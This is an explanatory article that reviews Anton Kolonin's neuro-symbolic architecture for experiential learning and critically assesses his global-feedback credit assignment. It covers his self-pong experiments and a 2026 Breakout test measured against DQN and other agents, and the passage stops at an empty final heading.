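# Anton Kolonin's neuro-symbolic architecture for learning from experience

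## How an agent learns from delayed reward, and what Kolonin proposed

Anton Kolonin is an artificial intelligence researcher at Novosibirsk State University in Russia and the founder of Aigents, a software project. In a 2018 talk, *Decentralized AI marketplace SingularityNET, Integrating social intelligence services Aigents*, he was also listed as AI and blockchain architect at SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. In October 2021, Kolonin presented a design for an agent that learns from its own experience at AGI 2021, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task). Springer published the design as a ten-page chapter, Kolonin (2022), *Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Experiential Learning in Discrete and Functional Environments*. The chapter proposes that an agent should be able to store what it learns both as readable statements and as neural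 network weights, and that it should credit all its recent steps equally when a reward arrives. Kolonin tested the second idea, and part of the first, on a small computer game of ping-pong.

### Reward that comes late

The game is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent starts in some situation (a state), does something (an action) and receives a number (a reward). In ping-pong, the state is the position of the ball and the racket, and the actions are to move the racket left, move it right or leave it alone. The agent receives a positive reward for a successful return and a negative one for a miss, but nobody shows it the right move. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), distinguish the subject by two features, trial-and-error search and rewards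 that may come well after the actions that earned them.

Delay makes the problem hard. Suppose the agent acts five times and gets a reward only when the ball reaches the far wall. One or two of those actions put the racket in the ball's way. Others may have been unnecessary movements, and anything the agent did after the hit made no difference. The reward is a single number, so the agent can't tell from it which actions helped. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described this in 1961 as the credit-assignment problem, and Sutton and Barto regard every method in their book as, in a sense, an attempt to solve it.

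Kolonin finds "reinforcement learning" too narrow a name for what an agent should do, and prefers *experiential learning*, a term he takes from the education theorists Alice and David Kolb. In the AGI 2021 chapter, it covers any learning from interaction with an environment. An agent may watch how its surroundings change (unsupervised learning), or score itself against built-in measures or ones it has worked out (self-supervised learning). It may also take guidance from a teacher. Kolonin calls this semi-supervised learning, although most of the field uses that term for training on both labelled and unlabelled data. Experiential learning also includes reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives an explicit reward.

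Kolonin (2026), in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, calls reinforcement learning a marginal case because in real automation the reward is often sparse, late or only implicit in what the agent observes. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, add the agent's own needs to the states it learns about. The 2021 agent, however, received one explicit signal for success and another for failure, so its results bear on ordinary reinforcement learning.

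### The same knowledge in two forms

AI has two long-established ways of storing knowledge. Symbolic knowledge consists of statements with named parts. Kolonin gave rules of this kind for ping-pong in the slides for his February 2021 talk, *Обоснование нейросимвольной архитектуры общего искусственного интеллекта на примере обучения с подкреплением* (roughly, "The case for a neuro-symbolic architecture of general AI, with reinforcement learning as the example"). Under one of them, the agent moves right if the ball is at the top left, the racket is on the left and no reward has just arrived. Sub-symbolic knowledge consists of the connection strengths in a neural network, numbers that usually have no meaning individually.

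Here, "interpretable" means that a person can read the stored knowledge, find the statement that led to an action, and change it if it is wrong. The slides contrast this with an imaginary conversation in which a user asks a neural network why it recommends something. The network replies only that this is how its model was trained, and when the user asks for a correction, it asks for more data.

Kolonin applies the word both to the description of the game that the agent receives and to the model that the agent builds from it. The word can fit the description without fitting the model, since an agent could receive named coordinates and still store everything it learned from them in network weights.

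The first proposal, *horizontal neuro-symbolic integration*, is to hold the same knowledge in both forms and move it between them. Kolonin's chapter uses a horse as the example. On one side is a graph, with labels for the horse's properties and weighted links between them. On the other is a neural network with the same knowledge spread across the connections between its layers. The February slides have a version with numbers, built on this rule:

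(hooves AND tail) AND ((white AND black) OR brown) → horse

The matching network has weights of 0.5 and 1.0, which make sense if each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the total reaches 1. Two inputs weighted 0.5 then work as an AND, because both are needed to reach 1, and inputs weighted 1.0 work as an OR, because either is enough. For a brown animal with hooves and a tail, the body unit gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the coat unit gets 1. The last unit weights each of these by 0.5, so it reaches 1 and switches on. For a red animal with the same body, the coat unit gets 0, so the last unit reaches only 0.5 and stays off.

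The rule also rejects an all-white horse, because white counts only in combination with black. Anyone who reads the formula can see the mistake and correct it, but it is harder to spot in the network, where it appears as two values of 0.5.

The slide's "Transfer" arrow runs from the symbols to the network. An agent quickly learns a rule, perhaps from another agent that states it in a symbolic language, and then converts it into weights that it can apply quickly. The "Explain" arrow runs the other way, where the agent turns what its network has learned into statements that it can check by probabilistic reasoning or pass on to others.

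Converting between symbolic formulas and network weights is the difficult part, and neither the chapter nor the slides give a procedure for it. A formula with five properties is easy to turn into weights by hand. Recovering a formula from a trained network is much harder, because nothing in ordinary training makes a given unit correspond to "tail" or "brown". Kolonin's experiments run symbolic and network learners separately on the same game and compare how fast each learns. They can show that both forms can represent a solution, but they do not attempt conversion between the two, which remains a proposal.

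Kolonin contrasts this with *vertical* integration, which puts neural networks and symbolic knowledge at different levels of one system. In a vertical horse-recogniser, a network would detect hooves, a tail and a brown coat in the picture, and a reasoning program above it would apply the rule. The network itself would never need to contain the rule. Kolonin ends his chapter by calling for more work on both designs, which he does not see as rivals.

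The argument for keeping two copies of the same knowledge relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman's System 1 is fast, associative and intuitive, and his System 2 is slow and deliberate. In Kolonin's scheme, the network corresponds to System 1 and the symbols to System 2. He adds that System 1 acts fast but learns slowly, and that System 2 does the reverse. If so, an agent should learn using symbols and act using the network's weights. The chapter's introduction swaps the labels, calling System 1 "slow" and System 2 "fast", but its second section uses them correctly.

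### Credit for every step at once

The second proposal deals with the late reward. The methods that Kolonin sets out to replace pass reward backwards one step at a time, and he calls this *local feedback*. His main example is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, as an estimate of the reward still to come if it takes that action there. After every step it revises the number, by a rule that Sutton and Barto write in this form:

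Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount γ makes a later reward worth a little less than an immediate one. Each step's value depends on the value of the step after it, so in this basic form a reward at the end of a sequence spreads back one step per attempt.

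*Global feedback* removes the chain. When feedback arrives, the agent changes every step in its *attention focus* (the steps since the last feedback event) by the same amount. Each step gets the whole reward rather than a share of it.

For example, an agent might repeat the same five steps in every rally and receive a reward of 1 after the fifth. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
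| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global feedback, after rally 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning, after rally 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q-learning, after rally 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Q-learning, after rally 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Q-learning, after rally 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Q-learning, after rally 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |

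In the first rally, Q-learning changes only the value of the last step, to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second, the value of the fourth step becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The value of the first step doesn't change until the fifth rally, when it becomes about a fiftieth of the reward. Sutton and Barto show the same slow learning in a small maze, where plain one-step Q-learning needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route.

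Kolonin objects that local feedback is slow and that it gives the most credit to the latest steps, even when they had nothing to do with the result. Q-learning does misplace credit this way at first, but the error tends to fade. If the reward comes when the ball reaches the far wall, Q-learning first credits whatever the racket was doing while the ball was already on its way. Once the agent has tried the alternatives and found that they all end in the same reward, their values even out and it has no reason to prefer one.

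Global feedback gives full credit to irrelevant steps. If the first two steps of the rally were twitches, they get a value of 1, the same as the move that met the ball. Failures could correct this over time, since a useless move should turn up in lost rallies as well as won ones. But the same rule also penalizes every good move in a rally lost through one bad move, and in the 2021 experiments negative global feedback made learning worse.

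Learning therefore depends heavily on where the attention focus begins and ends, which Kolonin calls the main problem. In his solution, any feedback, good or bad, ends one focus and starts the next. This works if each reward or penalty results from what the agent has done since the previous one. It can fail if, for example, the agent gets one reward for hitting the ball and a second when the ball reaches the far wall. The hit ends the focus, so the second reward goes entirely to steps after the hit, none of which helped. Long gaps between feedback also cause problems, because the focus fills up with steps that have little to do with the outcome. Kolonin reports something like this on larger game fields with later feedback, where occasional rewards ended up attached to more or less random moves, and he concedes that the problem of delayed reward "is not solved in full".

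### Monte Carlo methods

Kolonin presents global feedback as an idea from neuroscience and psychology. The chapter cites work on the stability of synapses and on schizophrenia, and the slides link the idea to dopamine and to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Both the chapter and the 2026 paper compare global feedback only with step-by-step methods, which in the 2026 paper means DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. Neither text mentions Monte Carlo methods, which is a serious gap because these standard textbook methods also credit a whole sequence at once.

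The idea goes back to the 1940s. Sutton and Barto quote a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a machine that makes random choices where it has no rule and records them as tentative. A pain signal cancels the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built MENACE, a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Each box held beads in different colours for the possible moves, and a bead drawn at random decided the move. After each game, Michie added beads to the boxes used in play or removed them, depending on the result.

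A modern Monte Carlo method updates its value estimates only after an episode ends, such as one complete game. For each step, it calculates the return, which is the total reward from that step to the end, and averages it with the returns from earlier visits to the same state and action. In the five-step rally, with no discount, every step has a return of 1, so a Monte Carlo learner gives all five steps a value of 1 after the first rally, just as global feedback does.

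The textbook has a worked example of the same contrast, in which an agent walks through three states and finishes with a return of 1. A one-step method changes its estimate for the last state only, while a method that looks three or more steps ahead raises all three "by the same amount". These n-step methods fill the range between one-step learning and Monte Carlo. Giving equal credit to the whole stretch is one end of that range, which others had already explored. In Sutton and Barto's test on a longer walk of 19 states, the intermediate methods did best.

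Global feedback resembles a Monte Carlo method but differs in two ways. It splits the game at every feedback event, whereas a Monte Carlo learner normally counts rewards to the end of the episode, and it keeps a running total instead of an average. After five successful rallies, the total for each step is 5, while the Monte Carlo average is still 1. The difference matters when some steps come up more often than others. If the agent counts only successes, a step that led to reward in all five of its rallies has the same total as one that did so in five out of twenty, although their averages are 1 and 0.25. For a fixed way of playing, the average also approaches the true expected return as visits accumulate, but Kolonin offers no such guarantee for the total.

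Global feedback can still be a reasonable rule for a small game, where it may well lead to faster learning than one-step Q-learning. The 2021 experiments don't show whether it does, because they include neither a Q-learning agent nor a Monte Carlo one.

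## The 2021 agent and its ping-pong experiments

Kolonin tested the design on *self-pong*, a one-player ping-pong game on a small grid with the racket at the bottom. A "Sad" signal switches on when the ball hits the floor, and a "Happy" signal switches on after a successful return. Kolonin's AGI 2021 chapter describes the game as a simplified version of Atari Breakout, which adds a wall of bricks to knock out.

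### How the agent makes a decision

The agent has four memories. *Base Values* holds its fundamental goals, which here are to get Happy and avoid Sad. The *Evidence Log* records the state of the game at every step, and the *Action Log* records what the agent did. *Models* holds the state changes the agent has learned from the two logs, along with the action that went with each change and the change's probability.

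Three processes work on these memories. The *Predictor* builds the Models from the logs, the *Decider* chooses the next action, and the *Compressor* deletes chance or irrelevant entries to save memory. Kolonin reports no test of the Compressor.

Suppose the ball is at the top centre, the racket is at the bottom centre and neither signal is on. The Evidence Log records this state. The Decider searches the Models for similar situations and finds one in which moving right led to Happy, which Base Values marks as an outcome to seek. It moves the racket right, and the Action Log records the move. If the Decider had found no match, it would have moved the racket at random. A few steps later the ball meets the racket and Happy switches on. The Predictor then goes back through both logs to the previous feedback event and credits every step since.

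Kolonin took the outline from the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, whose theory of functional systems treats behaviour as a cycle of setting a goal, acting and checking the result against expectations. In self-pong, Happy and Sad serve as this check.

### One position described in two ways

Kolonin's February 2021 slides have a rule for the position above in the functional representation, which uses named quantities, and in the discrete representation, which uses pixels:

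BallY(Top) BallX(Center) RocketX(Center) Happy(False) => Move(Right)

Pixel(0,2) Pixel(4,2) Happy(False) => Move(Right)

Kolonin spells "racket" as "rocket". The pixel rule counts rows and columns from zero, apparently on a five-by-five board. Pixel(0,2) is the middle of the top row, where the ball is, and Pixel(4,2) is the middle of the bottom row, where the racket is. A person who knows the game can work that out, but the agent gets only two unlabeled lit cells.

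Neither rule includes the direction the ball is moving. Going right is a good idea only if the ball is heading right, so a rule based on a single moment can easily be wrong half the time.

The functional description has five inputs on any board: two coordinates for the ball, one for the racket, and the Happy and Sad signals. The discrete description has one input per cell plus the two signals, so it has 10 on a 2 by 4 board and 82 on an 8 by 10 board. The difference is smaller if a network needs a separate input for every possible value of a coordinate. On an 8 by 10 board, the functional description would then need 26 or 28 position inputs, depending on which side is the width, compared with 80 for the discrete one.

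Although the pixel version has more inputs, it has hardly any more states to learn about, because each combination of ball and racket positions corresponds to one pair of lit pixels.

### Three learning models

Kolonin compared three ways of learning from the logs. The *Sequential* model, which he classes as symbolic, stores whole stretches of play from one feedback event to the next. If the agent moved right twice, then stayed, and received Happy feedback, the model stores those states and actions as a successful sequence. When a later rally opens the same way, it repeats the stored actions. Kolonin calls this "one-shot" learning because one success is enough.

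The Sequential model has two optional additions. With *avoidance*, the agent also stores the sequences that ended in Sad. When it has no successful sequence to follow and must choose at random, it rules out choices that would repeat a failure. With *fuzzy matching*, if no stored sequence matches exactly, the agent can follow the most similar one, as long as the similarity passes a threshold between 0 and 1 (0.5 in the reported experiments).

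The *State-Action* model, which Kolonin classes as sub-symbolic, is a network of three layers. The inputs are facts about the game, the middle layer represents combinations of them (compound states), and the outputs are actions. When Happy arrives, the agent strengthens the connection between state and action for every step since the last feedback. It can optionally weaken the connections after Sad. In strict mode, the agent follows the network only if the current state predicts an action perfectly. In fuzzy mode, it needs only a certainty above the threshold.

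This network is much simpler than those used in deep learning. Its middle layer represents states of the game, and its weights are running totals of feedback. A person could read it as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, so the term "sub-symbolic" fits it only loosely.

The *Change-Action* model is the same network as the State-Action model, except that it links actions to a pair of states, the previous one and the current one. It can therefore distinguish a ball moving left from one moving right, which the State-Action model can't do. This ability should matter a good deal in ping-pong, but Kolonin's stated findings do not compare the two models.

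### How Kolonin measured learning

Kolonin ran the learning models on boards of 2×4, 4×6, 6×8 and 8×10, using both representations of the game. The agent received Happy feedback when the ball hit the racket in the immediate condition, and only when the returned ball reached the ceiling in the delayed condition.

The measure was the success rate during training, the number of positive signals divided by the total number of positive and negative signals. It reflects how fast the agent learned, because an agent that stops missing early collects fewer negative signals. If two agents each get 100 signals and both end up playing perfectly, one that missed 20 balls while learning scores 80% and one that missed 40 scores 60%.

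The score also depends on how long training lasts. The agent that missed 20 balls and then none would score 98% if training ran to 1,000 signals. To account for this, Kolonin used the same training length for every learning model on a given board and type of feedback, so those comparisons are fair. The length was the number of epochs (rounds of training) until an agent could play without missing. According to the slides, this was 50 epochs for a 2 by 6 board and 1,000 for a 6 by 8 board, so Kolonin's averages across board sizes combine scores from training periods of different lengths.

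Luck also matters more on the small boards. In the slides' rules, the racket is a single pixel. If the smallest board is two cells wide, a racket moving at random would be under the ball about half the time there, compared with about an eighth of the time on a board eight cells wide. Kolonin reports no score for a random player, so it is unclear how much of each success rate came from learning.

### What the experiments found

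Kolonin lists six findings. All six appeared as preliminary conclusions on the February slides, eight months before the AGI Conference session on 18 October 2021.

The agent learned the game in about the same number of epochs from pixels as from named coordinates, but it ran much faster and used less energy with coordinates. Kolonin restates this result in 2026, saying that the two versions performed at the same level but the pixel version was much slower and took more resources to run.

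Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming*, conclude from the result that an agent can learn the same task however its environment is represented. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the learning models store and look up whole states, and the two descriptions have almost the same states under different names. With exact matching, renaming the states should barely change what the agent learns, though it should change how long each comparison takes.

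Coordinates would be more useful to an agent that could generalize, for example by learning to move towards the ball wherever it is. That rule is shorter and simpler to express with BallX and RocketX than with pixels. Self-pong would be a good test of whether an agent can discover such a rule, but none of the three models searches for one.

Kolonin and colleagues also sketch how an agent might learn ping-pong in stages. It would first learn to tell moving objects from stationary ones, then to control the racket, then to hit the ball, and finally to play by the rules. The 2021 agent didn't perform the first stage. In the functional version Kolonin supplied the objects, and in the discrete version the agent learned directly from patterns of pixels. In his chapter, Kolonin writes that turning pixels into objects "remains a challenge".

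Avoidance and fuzzy matching both helped in the experiments. This is plausible because avoidance keeps the agent from repeating a mistake, and fuzzy matching lets it use its experience in positions it has not met before.

Delayed feedback reduced learning speed by about 10–15%. The delay changes which moves get credit, but not the length of the attention focus, because the ball makes a full trip up and down between rewards in either version. Moves made while the ball is rising can help bring about the next hit, and immediate feedback credits them for it. Delayed feedback credits them for the previous hit instead, so the agent is rewarded for wherever it happened to wander when it should have been preparing for the ball to come back.

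Replacing the stored sequences with a network made the agent run much faster but learn slightly more slowly. This fits Kolonin's view that network knowledge is quick to use and slow to acquire, and it is the only finding that bears on that part of the argument. But the speed may have little to do with whether the knowledge is held in symbols or a network. At each step the Sequential agent has to compare its recent play with a library of stored sequences. With three possible actions, a five-step rally has 243 possible action sequences, and a ten-step rally has 59,049. The State-Action agent only looks up the current state, and a set of readable rules about single states would be just as quick to search.

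Negative global feedback made learning much worse, and in some cases impossible. It penalizes every move in a lost rally, including the good ones. Avoidance also uses failures, but it helped because it is more selective. It rules out repeating a particular failed sequence, and only when the agent would otherwise be guessing.

### How far the claims hold

Kolonin writes that the agent eventually learned to play without failures under all the conditions discussed, and concludes that one-shot learning works "to the same extent in all explored configurations". Both statements are too broad, because he also found that negative feedback sometimes prevented learning and that the agent failed on larger boards with later feedback. They probably hold for the four board sizes and two feedback timings if the agent learns from success alone. He doesn't say when negative feedback prevented learning, or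 how large a board was too large.

The term "one-shot" needs a similar qualification. The agent can repeat a successful sequence after seeing it once, but it still has to find that sequence by trial and error, and it needs other sequences for rallies that start differently. The slides show 1,000 epochs for a 6 by 8 board, which suggests that learning the whole game took a lot of practice.

The results also depend on chance, because the agent begins with random moves. An early lucky return gives it a sequence to copy, so it spends less time guessing. The chapter doesn't report how many times the experiments were repeated or how much the results varied between runs. Small differences, such as the slightly slower learning with the network, are therefore hard to interpret. Kolonin published a video of the agent learning, along with the code, which others could use to repeat the experiments.

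Without an outside method for comparison, the experiments also can't support Kolonin's statement that his approach is practical for shortening learning times.

The biggest gap is the missing conversion between symbols and network weights. In self-pong, converting sequences into weights would have been easy. The Sequential model stores every step of each successful rally, and the State-Action model adds to a weight for each such step. A program could therefore turn stored sequences into a network just by counting how often each action followed each state. Kolonin could then have tested whether an agent that learned with sequences played as well, and faster, after the conversion.

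Going the other way is harder, even here. The weights hold the totals for each state and action but not the order of events or which steps belonged to the same rally, so they aren't enough to reconstruct the original sequences. The agent could still state a rule such as "in this position, going right has usually worked". That would be a kind of explanation, and a person could check it against a table this small. But it would be little evidence of whether the method works for a network in which no unit stands for a recognizable state.

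### The rerun with reward and punishment weighted separately

Kolonin returned to self-pong with Vladimir Krykov in a paper published in Russian in September 2025 and in English in March 2026. They extended the 2021 program so that the agent tracked two new needs in addition to Happy and Sad: Novelty, for meeting new states, and Expectedness, for being able to predict what comes next. As before, the agent stored either whole sequences between feedback events or separate transitions, and it used global feedback.

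Each need could have its own priority, a number that sets how much the need counts when the agent updates what it has learned. Kolonin and Krykov varied only the priorities of Happy and Sad, and measured the other two needs without changing theirs. When reward and punishment counted equally, learning slowed, and with some learning models, boards and feedback delays the agent could not learn the game at all. When reward counted for more, learning stayed stable and the agent learned under every condition they tried. The Russian version includes only the result for equal priorities, and the English version adds the result for favouring reward.

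Here is a made-up example of how the weighting could have this effect. Suppose going right is the best move in a certain position, but the agent often spoils the rally later. It has gone right five times, winning twice and losing three times, and left five times, losing every time.

| How feedback counts | Total for going right | Total for going left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 2 | 0 |
| Reward and punishment equally | −1 | −5 |
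| Punishment at a quarter of reward | 1.25 | −1.25 |

With equal weights, the best move has a negative total because the agent is still a poor player and loses most rallies whatever it does in this position. An agent that only follows positive totals would go back to guessing. If punishment counts for less, the two wins are enough for the agent to keep the move.

Kolonin and Krykov explain the result by saying that punishment discourages the agent from exploring new strategies, because a new strategy usually fails at first and the agent is punished for trying it. This is plausible, but the same result could arise in another way. In the example, the agent could try new moves as often as before but fail to keep the good ones. An untried move would even have an advantage, since its total of zero is higher than −1.

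The program already records Novelty, which could help decide between these explanations. If punishment stops the agent from exploring, Novelty should fall when punishment is weighted more heavily. If good moves get blamed for lost rallies, Novelty could stay high while the agent keeps losing. Kolonin and Krykov plotted Novelty during learning, but they do not report how it changed with the weights. They also do not give the weights they used or the resulting success rates, so the rerun supports the 2021 finding on punishment but does not show how large the effect is.

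## The 2026 test on the Atari game Breakout

Kolonin tested a new version of the agent on Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, in a paper he posted in May 2026 and revised in October. Other researchers' scores are widely available for Breakout, but there are none for self-pong because it is Kolonin's own game. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick earns between one and seven points, depending on its row, and the player loses one of five lives with each miss. A full wall is worth 432 points and the game has two walls, so the highest possible score is 864.

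The new agent keeps global feedback but has no neural network. It stores everything it learns in a graph of readable states. The test is therefore relevant to delayed reward and interpretability, but not to moving knowledge between symbols and network weights.

### From the screen to a move

The agent has three layers. The first turns each frame of the game, a grid of grey pixels, into a short list of numbers. Kolonin wrote a simple image-processing program that looks for patches that differ from the background and takes them to be the ball and the paddle. It keeps only their horizontal positions. The agent adds its last action and two feedback signals, one for scoring and one for losing a life, and the full list is one state.

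The second layer records which states follow which. Each entry in the graph is a transition from the last few states to the next one, with two numbers attached, *utility* and *evidence count*. The agent raises the utility of every transition since the previous feedback when it breaks a brick, and lowers it when it loses a life. Both events raise the evidence count. Kolonin's full formula for utility, which comes from his theory of an agent's needs, can also weight the needs differently and subtract the energy an action uses. For Breakout, he gave scoring and survival equal weight and left energy out.

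The third layer chooses the move. It looks up the most recent states in the graph and finds the next state that has the highest utility U:

next state = argmax over s of U(recent states → s)

The agent then performs the action recorded in that state. Suppose the ball has just moved from position 78 to 80 and the paddle is at 100. If the graph holds one continuation in which the agent went left, with a utility of 40, and another in which it went right, with a utility of −3, the agent goes left. If the graph doesn't contain the recent states, the agent uses fuzzy matching, as in self-pong, and moves at random if nothing is similar enough.

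These are the main settings that Kolonin compared:

| Setting | Values tried | Value chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past states used for the lookup | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Feedback used for learning | none, positive only, both kinds | both kinds |
| Similarity threshold | seven values from 0.75 to 0.999 | 0.9 or 0.95 |
| Lowest utility a transition may have | no limit, 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Times the agent must have met the past states | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
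| Times it must have met the transition | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Multiply utility by evidence count | yes, no | no |

With one past state, the agent could not learn to play well from scratch. As in self-pong, a single state does not show the ball's direction, so its stored continuations include some in which the ball went left and some in which it went right. The decision rule makes this worse because the agent takes its action from the continuation with the highest utility, even if the ball is now going the other way. Two past states show the ball's direction, so the remaining continuations differ mainly in what the agent did.

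The similarity measure can also give a high score to two states that call for opposite moves. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and compares their directions, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. A state with the ball at 80 and the paddle at 100 calls for the opposite move from one with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 80, yet their similarity is 16,000 / 16,400, or about 0.98. If the agent compares raw pixel positions like these, a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 lets it treat one state as the other when it has nothing closer in memory, while a threshold of 0.99 would prevent this. Kolonin doesn't say whether he rescales the positions first.

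The last row of the table is a missed opportunity. Suppose one transition has led to five successes and no failures, and another to 13 successes and seven failures. Their utilities are 5 and 6, so the agent prefers the less reliable one. Multiplying by the evidence count widens the gap, to 25 against 120. Dividing by it would give the average result, 1 against 0.3, and reverse the choice. The graph already stores both numbers needed for this Monte Carlo average, but Kolonin did not include it in the comparison.

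### Learning from a player that knows the rules

In the first phase, Kolonin wrote a player with a built-in strategy. It received the positions of the ball and paddle and moved the paddle to meet the ball. Over 100 games it averaged 553 points, with a best score of 856. He attributes the lost points to a known fault in the emulated game that lets the paddle pass through the right-hand wall.

The learning agent stored this player's states and actions in its graph, assigning credit for feedback as usual. It then played 100 games from the graph without further learning and averaged 544, with a best score of 860, so the graph had captured almost all of the demonstrated skill.

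In two more runs of 100 games, the agent started from the same graph and kept learning. With both kinds of feedback, it averaged 787 and reached the maximum of 864. With positive feedback only, Kolonin gives 839 as both the average and the highest score. That would require every game to end on exactly 839, but he also reports that scores rose quickly during the first ten games, so at least one of the two figures or the description of the early games must be wrong. If 839 is the highest score, the average was lower and might not have beaten the 787 from learning with both kinds of feedback.

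The agent used only one past state in all these runs, so a single state is enough for good play after a good lesson. This is probably because the rule-following player always moved to meet the ball, so any stored continuation the agent picks probably contains a sensible action. An agent that starts from random moves also stores bad actions in its graph, so picking the wrong continuation does more harm.

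### Learning from scratch

The second phase was a quick exploration without fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices and let someone repeat a run exactly. Kolonin ran the agent for 1,000 games at a time, with different thresholds and kinds of feedback. With two past states, most runs averaged 15 to 60 points, and their best games reached about 100.

In a few runs, however, the agent passed 400 points after several hundred games, nearly enough to clear the first wall, and mostly stayed above that score. Kolonin continued such runs for up to 19 more batches of 1,000 games. The average remained above 400 and rose slowly, and the agent occasionally achieved a perfect score of 864.

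The third phase was more systematic, and the scores were much lower. Across 30 fixed seeds, the averages over 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30. None of these runs can have resembled the quick learners, since 100 games at 400 points would be enough to bring a 1,000-game average to at least 40. The quick learners that Kolonin plots used a similarity threshold of 0.99, while the runs on the 30 seeds used 0.9. The stricter threshold may have helped, but in a later comparison on one seed, 0.9 and 0.95 did better than 0.99. The quick learners may also have been lucky.

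That later comparison used seed 41, the best of the 30. Kolonin searched for good settings on this seed alone, and the best thresholds gave it averages of 25.8 and 31. These settings may not suit other seeds, especially since seed 41's success already depended on the original settings. Learning from both kinds of feedback also did better in the search, whereas failures had made learning worse in self-pong. However, results from one seed are weak evidence that failures no longer harm learning.

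Kolonin then tried seven seeds at both thresholds and chose three for longer runs: the one with the highest average, the one with the lowest, and one in between. Each played 5,000 games at each threshold, for six runs in total. He measured the average score over the last 500 games of each run, and highlighted a score of 120 after 30 million frames and one of 196 after 41 million. These appear to be the final scores of two separate runs rather than one agent's progress.

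Every long run had the same number of games, but a better player survives longer, so successful runs used more frames. The run that scored 196 used about 8,200 frames per game, and the one that scored 120 used about 6,000. Kolonin suggests that an agent that keeps losing quickly also learns less from each attempt, because it sees less of the game. He concedes that he should perhaps have planned the experiments by steps instead of games, and that the agent's dependence on the seed needs more work.

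### The older scores

Kolonin compares these results mainly with systems from the previous decade. The best known is DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven Atari games from the pixels and the score in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN received the last four frames together. It averaged 168 on Breakout, with a best game of 225. The human score of 31 in the same comparison is the median after about two hours of play.

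Kolonin gives DQN's training length as 5.4 million frames in one place and 50 million in another. Mnih and colleagues trained it for 10 million. The lower figure comes from counting each of 50 epochs as 30 minutes of play, but the 30 minutes in Mnih and colleagues' paper were computing time. The higher figure may come from a later version of DQN, published in 2015. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a replication of that later version, used 50 million steps of four frames each and lists the 2015 version's Breakout score as 401.

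DQN reached 168 after 10 million frames, about a quarter of the number Kolonin's agent used to reach 196. This undercuts his claim that the alternatives need at least 50 million frames to score over 100. DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame of Breakout, so the 10 million may leave out the skipped frames. If so, DQN saw 40 million frames, about as many as Kolonin's agent. Even then, DQN would have roughly tied with a run of his agent on a selected seed.

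Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN, looks slower, but it was tested on a harder version of the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports average scores of 54 after 10 million frames, 122 after 50 million, 133 after 100 million and 175 after 200 million. In that test, the emulator ignored the agent's choice and repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, and the agent received no signal when it lost a life. Kolonin's agent learns from lost lives, and the version of Breakout he used has no random repeats.

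Random repeats also guard against memorized play. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that without them, the emulator always responds the same way to the same actions, so an agent can score well by memorizing one good sequence. The scores of Kolonin's agent vary too much from game to game for it to be replaying a single sequence. Still, an agent that looks up exact past situations could be more fragile than its scores make it appear, and a run with random repeats would test this.

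*MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025) is closer in spirit to Kolonin's project and describes a symbolic agent modelled on columns of cells in the brain's cortex. The agent reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and has to work out which part represents its paddle by finding the values that its own actions make most predictable. When a reward arrives, it credits the last 20 transitions, each getting 90% as much credit as the one after it. This method falls between one-step learning and global feedback, which gives equal credit. After 50,000 games, or about 170 million steps, the agent's average score was 50 and its best was 420.

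| Player | Average score | Training | What it received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 1.2 | None | Nothing |
| Human | 31 | About two hours | The screen |
| MARTI-5 | 50 | 170 million steps | Console memory |
| DQN (2013) | 168 | 10 million frames | Pixels |
| Rainbow-IQN (2019) | 175 | 200 million frames | Pixels |
| Kolonin's agent, two long runs | 120 and 196 | 30 and 41 million frames | Ball and paddle positions |
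| Kolonin's rule-following player | 553 | None | Ball and paddle positions |

Deep networks mastered Breakout years ago. By Kolonin's account, the 2019 system R2D2 scored between 837 and 864, and MuZero, which plans ahead using a model of the game that it learns itself, reached 864 in 2020. Kolonin suggests that his agent falls short of these systems because it doesn't plan, has no drive to explore and doesn't use multiple agents learning in parallel. Its advantage is that it needs little computing power. He ran everything on two laptops at 100 to 200 frames a second, two to three times the speed of normal play, and the study took about six weeks.

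### How much the hand-made features supply

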